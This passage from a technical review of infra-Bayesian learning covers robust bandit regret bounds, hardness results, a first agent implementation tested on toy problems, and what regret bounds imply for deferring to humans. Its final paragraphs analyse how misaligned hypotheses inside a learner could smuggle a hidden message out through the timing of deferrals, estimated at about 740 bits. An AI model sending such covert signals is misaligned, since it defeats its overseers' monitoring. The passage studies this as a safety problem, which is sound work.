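with unknown coefficients B, C and d (here C is a matrix, not the range of rewards). The learner represents the combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible by an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is small at first, so few bad outcomes seem possible and the arms look better than they are. The learner plays the arm with the best worst case. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it and lowers its expectations accordingly. It never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

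A simple version plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds and has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The improved version moves on as soon as the average outcome is surprising enough, which reduces regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant factors. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improved version, and they drafted the detailed proofs with the help of AI models.

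Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This is the natural shape when there are finitely many possible outcomes, since a distribution over them is a point in a simplex.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube. (A simplex of arms is fine, because the learner only needs to consider its corners.)
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

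In all three cases, the difficulty is planning. Even when the hypothesis is known, finding the arm with the highest guaranteed value is as hard as a standard graph problem. For the first two changes, that problem is MAX-CUT, which asks how to divide a graph's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An efficient learner would also solve the planning problem, because we could simulate the worst adversary for the known hypothesis, let the learner play against it, and randomly pick one of the arms the learner played. If the learner's regret is low, that arm is probably close to the best.

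Learning can still be hard when planning is easy. In another construction, each arm is a group of k people, and each hypothesis guarantees the full reward for one group. A planner that knows the hypothesis picks that group. But the adversary can show the learner the same network of acquaintances in every round and base the reward on the share of pairs in the chosen group who know each other. To earn the full reward, the learner must then find k people who all know one another, which is the NP-hard problem CLIQUE.

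These hardness results assume that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, which is unproven but widely believed. They also cover only the worst case, so a learner might still handle typical instances efficiently.

### Bounds for more general problems

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the approach to online decision making with richer observations. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the paper's regret bounds cover robust linear bandits and tabular reinforcement learning, which has finitely many states and actions, but don't address computing time.

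Their analysis adapts the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much a learner could lose to hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from its current estimate. The learner picks a probability for each action. An opponent then assigns weights to hypotheses to maximize the gap between their weighted average best guaranteed value and the reward the learner expects under its estimate. The weighted average of the squared distances between the hypotheses' predictions and the estimate's must not exceed a limit ε². If the coefficient is small, any hypothesis under which the learner could lose a lot must also make noticeably different predictions from the estimate, so the learner can detect it.

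Appel and Kosoy's "fuzzy" version has no sharp cutoff, so a hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can still have half the weight. If the learner would lose 0.4 under that hypothesis, the hypothesis adds 0.2 to the coefficient, but a strict limit on each hypothesis would exclude it.

Kosoy and Pathak also describe a related prediction framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David. Each hypothesis gives a *set* of permitted labels for every input, and the learner must name any one label from the true hypothesis's set. As with robust bandits, the learner is compared with one that knows the true hypothesis but not which permitted label will occur.

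### The first implementation

In the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of scaled probability measures with offsets, the pairs (m, b) from the previous section. It needs to store only the corners of the set, because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and therefore never creates new corners. With one measure in the list, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four simple bandit problems, as it should.

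The first test of Knightian uncertainty has two arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change arbitrarily at every step, so the agent can't reliably predict the next reward from past ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its expected regret relative to the better arm at each step is at most 0.3, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always picks the first arm can have an expected regret of 0.5 per step, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

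Aryal and colleagues compare their agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the permitted range, some of which pick the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would pick the second arm, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The test shows that a Bayesian agent with a badly chosen prior can do worse than the infra-Bayesian agent, but not that Bayesian agents generally do. The infra-Bayesian choice also doesn't minimise worst-case regret. An agent that picked the first arm at random 37.5% of the time would have a regret of at most about 0.19 per step, if the adversary couldn't see each random choice in advance.

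The second test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A transparent box always contains $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly both above and below this value. An agent following causal decision theory would take both boxes whatever the predictor's accuracy, because its choice can't change what is already in them. But the infra-Bayesian agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. An ordinary expected-reward maximiser that compared whole policies in the same way would have made the same choices.

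### A bandit with a trap

The most informative test is a bandit where one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm sometimes gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but it doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and assumes the worst case instead. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

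| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. Pulling that arm would then yield 9.6 less on average than pulling the other arm. If those settings are right, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once in a typical risky run, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it about 64 times.

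This caution hurts the infra-Bayesian agent in the safe worlds, where choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 per step. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The median and the 95th percentile leave out the rare risky runs, in which the Bayesian agent may have lost hundreds. Even if the Bayesian agent had a regret of 960 in 2% of runs, this would add only about 19 to its average regret, so it probably did better on average when its prior was right.

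The Bayesian agent also didn't need a very accurate prior to avoid the trap. For an agent that knows which arm is better, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability that the world is risky. This is below 0.3 whenever q is above 4%, so a Bayesian agent that assigned the risky world a 10% probability would also be cautious. The agent that failed assigned it 1% in a setting where 99% of worlds were risky.

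The title's claim holds for these comparisons, but they involve two-armed toy problems and priors chosen to be badly wrong. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of steps and that larger problems with many states and hypotheses remain open.

### What a regret bound means for deferral

None of these works measures coverage or counts deferrals. But if we treat "ask a human" as an arm whose reward is always 0, Kosoy's bounds imply that in the long run the learner does nearly as well as one that always asks, because the highest guaranteed value is then at least 0.

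In some cases, the regret bound also limits unnecessary deferral. Suppose the best action guarantees 0.08 per round, as in the running example with k = 10, and the learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000. If every arm yields only its guaranteed value, each deferral adds 0.08 to the regret, so the learner defers at most 12,500 times and its coverage is at least 98.75%. If the rounds in which the learner acts yield more than the guaranteed value, the surplus can offset the regret from further deferrals, and the bound no longer limits their number.

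The same bound allows over 100 mistakes that lose 9 each. The learner may make them early, because Kosoy's algorithm follows the most optimistic surviving hypothesis. This is nearly the reverse of the unanimity rule, since the learner acts if acting guarantees more than asking under any surviving hypothesis. Optimism is a good way to learn when the learner can recover from every mistake, but in a world with traps the first mistake could be permanent. None of the works above combines credal sets with the delegating agent's guarantee against traps.

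Another proposal from Kosoy concerns what misaligned hypotheses could do with their influence on a learner. The *Knightian entropy* of a credal set is the most information that someone could send by choosing distributions from the set while a receiver sees only the outcomes. It is zero for a set with one distribution. If there are two possible outcomes, it is 1 bit when the probability of the first can be anything from 0 to 1, about 0.53 bits when that probability must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and less than 0.01 bits when it must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

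To apply this to inner alignment, Kosoy lets the misaligned part of a learner's prior vary freely and considers the set of all behaviour that could result. The largest Knightian entropy of this set limits how much information can pass from misaligned hypotheses into the world through the learner. Kosoy aims to find low-regret algorithms for which this limit grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

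Such a measure could address Demski's concern that a hypothesis might communicate through the timing of its disagreements. In the earlier example with α = 10^−14, a misaligned hypothesis could cause about 47 deferrals before the imitator dropped it. If it fully controlled when they happened over a million steps, their timing could carry about 740 bits, enough for a message of around 90 characters. With the number of deferrals fixed at 47, this capacity grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, as Kosoy wants, but even a short message might do harm.
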